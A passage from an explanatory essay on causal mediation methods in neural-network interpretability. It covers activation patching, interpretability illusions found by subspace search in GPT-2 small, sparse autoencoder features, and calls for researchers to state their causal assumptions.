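- unit 3: a + b − c − d

A unit outputs 0 if its formula gives a negative number. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means the network assigns the input to class A instead of class B.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
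| Average of the two class A activations: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same class B input, shifted towards class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two class A activations give scores of 0.25 and 0.5, so "the score when the activation represents class A" has no single value. Zeus's outcome with a transplant likewise had no single value when two surgeons would get different results. We can define an average score by stating how common each activation is. If they are equally common, the average is 0.375, and if three quarters of class A inputs produce (1, 0, 1, 0), it is about 0.31. Researchers who patch from real prompts determine how common each activation is when they choose the prompts, even if they don't mention it.

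### Activations that no prompt produces

A patched run can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. When we noise a head, for example, there may be no prompt that produces both its patched output and the rest of the stream. The natural effect is still well defined, because "natural" refers to the mediator's value, not to the combination. But the network's response to an impossible combination may mislead us about how it processes ordinary text.

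Grant and colleagues show how easily patching part of an activation can produce values that don't occur naturally. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and all its natural values lie within a circle of radius r. If we take the first number from the circle's rightmost point and the second from its top, the result lies outside the circle, r√2 from its centre. If the natural values form a solid region without dents, patching always stays inside it only if the region is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

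Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence in language models for three kinds of intervention. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it. The third is a version of distributed alignment search, which learns directions along which patching changes the model's answers as some hypothesis predicts. For each method, they calculated how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match a natural set. In every case, this distance was larger than the distance between two natural sets. They did not measure patching a head's whole output from another prompt. That gives the head a natural value, but its sum with the bypass can still be unnatural.

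Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 changes nothing computed from the product. Other changes alter intermediate layers but cancel before the output. These are harmless to claims about the output but not to claims about the intermediate layers, so Grant and colleagues argue that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made.

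The last row of the table shows a harmful case. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B activation makes the network assign it to class A, as a researcher might have predicted. But the score comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The other class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1), changes class through unit 1, which some class A inputs also use. A researcher who sees only the change in the network's answer cannot tell these two mechanisms apart.

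An unnatural activation can also cause problems only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. Below 0.75, the shifted activation gives class A as before. Between 0.75 and 1, it gives class C, although no natural activation does so there. Researchers who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the alignment search, to reduce the divergence between patched and natural activations. For each patched activation, they average natural activations that have the intended values of the concepts, then penalise the patched activation's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a simulated task with ten classes, a version of the penalty cut the divergence from 0.032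 to 0.007, and the resulting directions worked better on classes left out of training.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller divergence does not rule out hidden mechanisms, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. Their own network also shows a weakness in using averages, because the average of the two class A activations scores 0 and the network would not assign it to class A. Moving the shifted activation to the nearest point between those two activations gives this same average. They take the resulting score of 0 as confirmation that the original change of class came from divergence, but averaging genuine class A activations also produces a point outside class A.

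### Another prompt, a mean or zero

Researchers who want to remove a component's contribution can replace its activation in several ways, and each produces a different quantity. Suppose the network is processing the treatment prompt:

| Replacement | Outcome | Difference from Y(1), on average |
|---|---|---|
| The activation from the reference version of the same prompt | Y(1, M(0)) | Total indirect effect |
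| The activation from a reference prompt drawn at random | Y(1, G(0)) | An interventional indirect effect, if the treatment prompts are also drawn at random |
| The mean activation over many prompts | Y(1, m), with m the mean | No natural effect |
| Zero | Y(1, 0) | No natural effect |

To estimate the interventional effect, we have to compare Y(1, G(0)) with a run in which the activation comes from a random treatment prompt. If we compare it with Y(1) instead, the difference also includes the effect of separating the activation from its own prompt.

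Inserting the mean activation can give a different score from inserting randomly drawn activations and averaging the resulting scores. In the small network, inserting one of the two class A activations at random gives an average score of 0.375, while inserting their mean gives 0. The two methods agree if everything after the activation is affine, which is rarely true of a real network.

Zero is not necessarily a neutral value for an activation. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero is a larger change than prompts normally cause. Performance may then drop only because later layers cannot handle such an unusual value. Fixing an activation at zero or its mean is still useful for measuring controlled direct effects, which compare the model's outputs on two versions of a prompt with the activation held at the same value.

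### Neurons, heads, directions and features

The choice of mediator affects the answer as much as the choice of replacement. The survey by Mueller and colleagues compares the main options:

| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | It combines many kinds of information |
| Attention head | Researchers can test each one, and it shows how information moves between words | It usually has several functions |
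| Neuron | It is the smallest built-in unit, and researchers can test each one | It often responds to several unrelated things |
| Direction | It can match a concept spread over many neurons | There are infinitely many, so finding one takes training or a hypothesis |

Suppose a neuron responds to both animal names and single digits. Patching its activation from a prompt about dogs into a prompt about arithmetic changes the information later layers receive about both digits and animals. We can measure the indirect effect through the neuron exactly, but we can't interpret it as the effect of either concept.

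Directions can avoid this problem, but some concepts need more than one. Mueller and colleagues mention evidence that language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which takes two dimensions. They also warn that training a method to find directions introduces new sources of error, because the directions are not built into the network.

### A direction the network may not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how such a search can go wrong. To patch an activation along a unit vector v, we replace its component along v with that of another activation and leave everything at right angles to v unchanged.

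Their example is a network that copies its input. An input x produces three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Nothing reads h₁. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5:

| What we patch | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
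| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction in which h₁ rises as h₂ falls | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect on the output, but patching the direction in which they rise together has the same effect as patching h₃. This patch turns part of the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂, which changes the output. Patching the direction in which h₁ rises as h₂ falls has an equal and opposite effect, so the two effects cancel in any normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because someone who tested only the first direction might think that the network used it to carry the input.

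They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, the model needs to know which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, where earlier work had found no significant contribution, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, to make the model prefer the wrong name:

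| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part is the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Many directions could therefore work like the one in the copying network. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual stream direction's.

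In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and argue that these effects are facts about how networks represent information. They also remove the disconnected part of h₃, the uncontroversial direction in the copying network, and report that only 20% of its effect remains. This test would therefore reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept.

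The 20% figure depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length, as Wu and colleagues do, which shrinks the patch. If we rescale it to length 1, so that we patch along the whole line, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, the full effect. But the test is still not useful here, because the copying network has only one output. Removing the disconnected part leaves the same line whichever direction we start from, so the suspicious direction would pass as well. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the hidden values can make the suspicious direction look like the genuine one.

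The results from GPT-2 matter more. Both groups obtained similar numbers. Wu and colleagues could make the model predict the wrong name about 4% of the time with the MLP direction and 70% with the residual stream direction, and they interpret the 4% as finding nothing. They also criticise the logit measure because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a drop of about 50% without changing any answer. However, GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so halving it is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that three components with effects this large would together be enough to change the answer.

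Much of this disagreement is about wording. Patching the MLP direction changes the score, so the direction has an indirect effect. This doesn't show that the model relies on the direction to process ordinary sentences, and the result for the whole MLP is evidence against that claim. If the MLP normally carried the order of the names, patching all of it should push the model towards the wrong name, but it pushes the model slightly away from it. Researchers who find a promising direction can run the same check by patching the whole component too.

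### Do autoencoders find the right features?

Sparse autoencoders can find directions without a hypothesis about the task. An encoder converts an activation x into a long list of feature values, f = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ sets most of them to zero. A decoder then approximates the activation as W₂f + b₂. Each feature's direction is a column of W₂. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises using many features at once.

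Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the features that sparse autoencoders find are the basic units of a model's computation. Such a set of features would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The researchers trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, and also studied two for Gemma 2 2B.

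One test of completeness added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If adding a feature improved the approximation, the feature probably carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. Features whose directions were not close to any in the smaller autoencoder usually improved it. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in the one with 768, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure".

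Larger autoencoders added missing pieces, but many of their features also combined simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into components that included science, famous people and Germany. When they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's components, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the components explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions.

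They explain the combinations with an example of coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine features can use one for each combination, which the training penalty favours. In the larger autoencoder, blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles each have their own feature, so "the effect of blue" is no longer the effect of one feature. Two researchers could study the same activations with different autoencoders and report different indirect effects for what they both call blue.

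Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the autoencoder's size to suit the task. This is also reasonable in mediation analysis, where an effect always depends on the chosen mediator. But a large indirect effect through a feature does not show that the feature is one of the network's own units.

### Which prompts does an average describe?

Even when the mediator and its replacement are clear, a patching result is usually an average over prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* proposes that researchers state both the distribution from which they draw prompts and the one from which they draw interventions. For example, a study might swap each of several internal variables with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. A probability of 0.5 makes the test much harsher, so the two averages measure different things.

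The paper also gives confidence intervals for scores between 0 and 1. With n independent draws, the true average lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires about 740 draws and a margin of 0.01 about 18,400. This guarantee fails if researchers monitor the results and stop when they like them, so the paper provides wider intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. It also provides a method that accounts for how much the scores vary, which reduced the number of draws needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in its experiments. Even a narrow interval applies only to the stated distribution of prompts.

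Researchers may also want to concentrate on prompts or patches that seem likely to break their explanation. A simple average would then exaggerate how often the explanation fails. The paper's solution is to keep drawing some interventions from the original distribution and give less weight to those that the search for failures made more common.

For denoising, the paper proposes dividing the patched run's gain over the reference run by the difference between the treatment and reference runs. This score is the pure indirect effect as a proportion of the total effect, calculated for each pair of prompts. To keep it between 0 and 1, the paper replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This can produce a positive average when the unadjusted average is zero. For example, if a head's proportion is 0.2 on half of the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, the adjustment raises the average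 from 0 to 0.1. Since many heads in GPT-2 small vary widely between prompts, researchers should also report the unadjusted average.

### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often present a good validation score as if it established a causal explanation. A patch may change the output as predicted but through a mechanism the network does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed. Similarly, changing an autoencoder feature may alter a model's behaviour even if the feature is not a basic unit. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues in support, although they put the share of features missing from a smaller autoencoder at about a third.

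Lin and Liu looked for a dedicated section on identification assumptions in 30 papers and found none. This is weak evidence, because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper had such a section. In a smaller audit, only one person coded the main text of ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately, not at random. None had a dedicated section, but six discussed their assumptions in part.

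Judgements about partial disclosure were also unreliable. The two coders of the 30 papers agreed 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that treated validation as identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements. The audits suggest that explicit statements are uncommon, but don't provide a reliable estimate of their frequency.

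Lin and Liu want researchers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

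For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the list of assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The fourth requirement is the most useful here because researchers can test many such assumptions by running the network again. For example, the score fell when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit, which is evidence against the assumption that the circuit is complete.

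The proposal uses "identification" more broadly than epidemiologists do. Patching identifies the indirect effect for a pair of prompts, so the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list concern the step from that effect to an explanation of how the network works. Their list leaves out details that determine which effect a study measures: the reference prompt, the replacement value, and whether the rest of the network processes the treatment prompt or the reference prompt. Reporting these details is easier than defending every assumption, and other researchers need them to repeat the experiment.

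Lin and Liu recognise that authors might fill a compulsory section with standard phrases, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests. Health research shows that a norm is not enough by itself. Epidemiologists have discussed the assumptions of mediation analysis for decades, yet few of the health studies in the reviews described earlier reported theirs.
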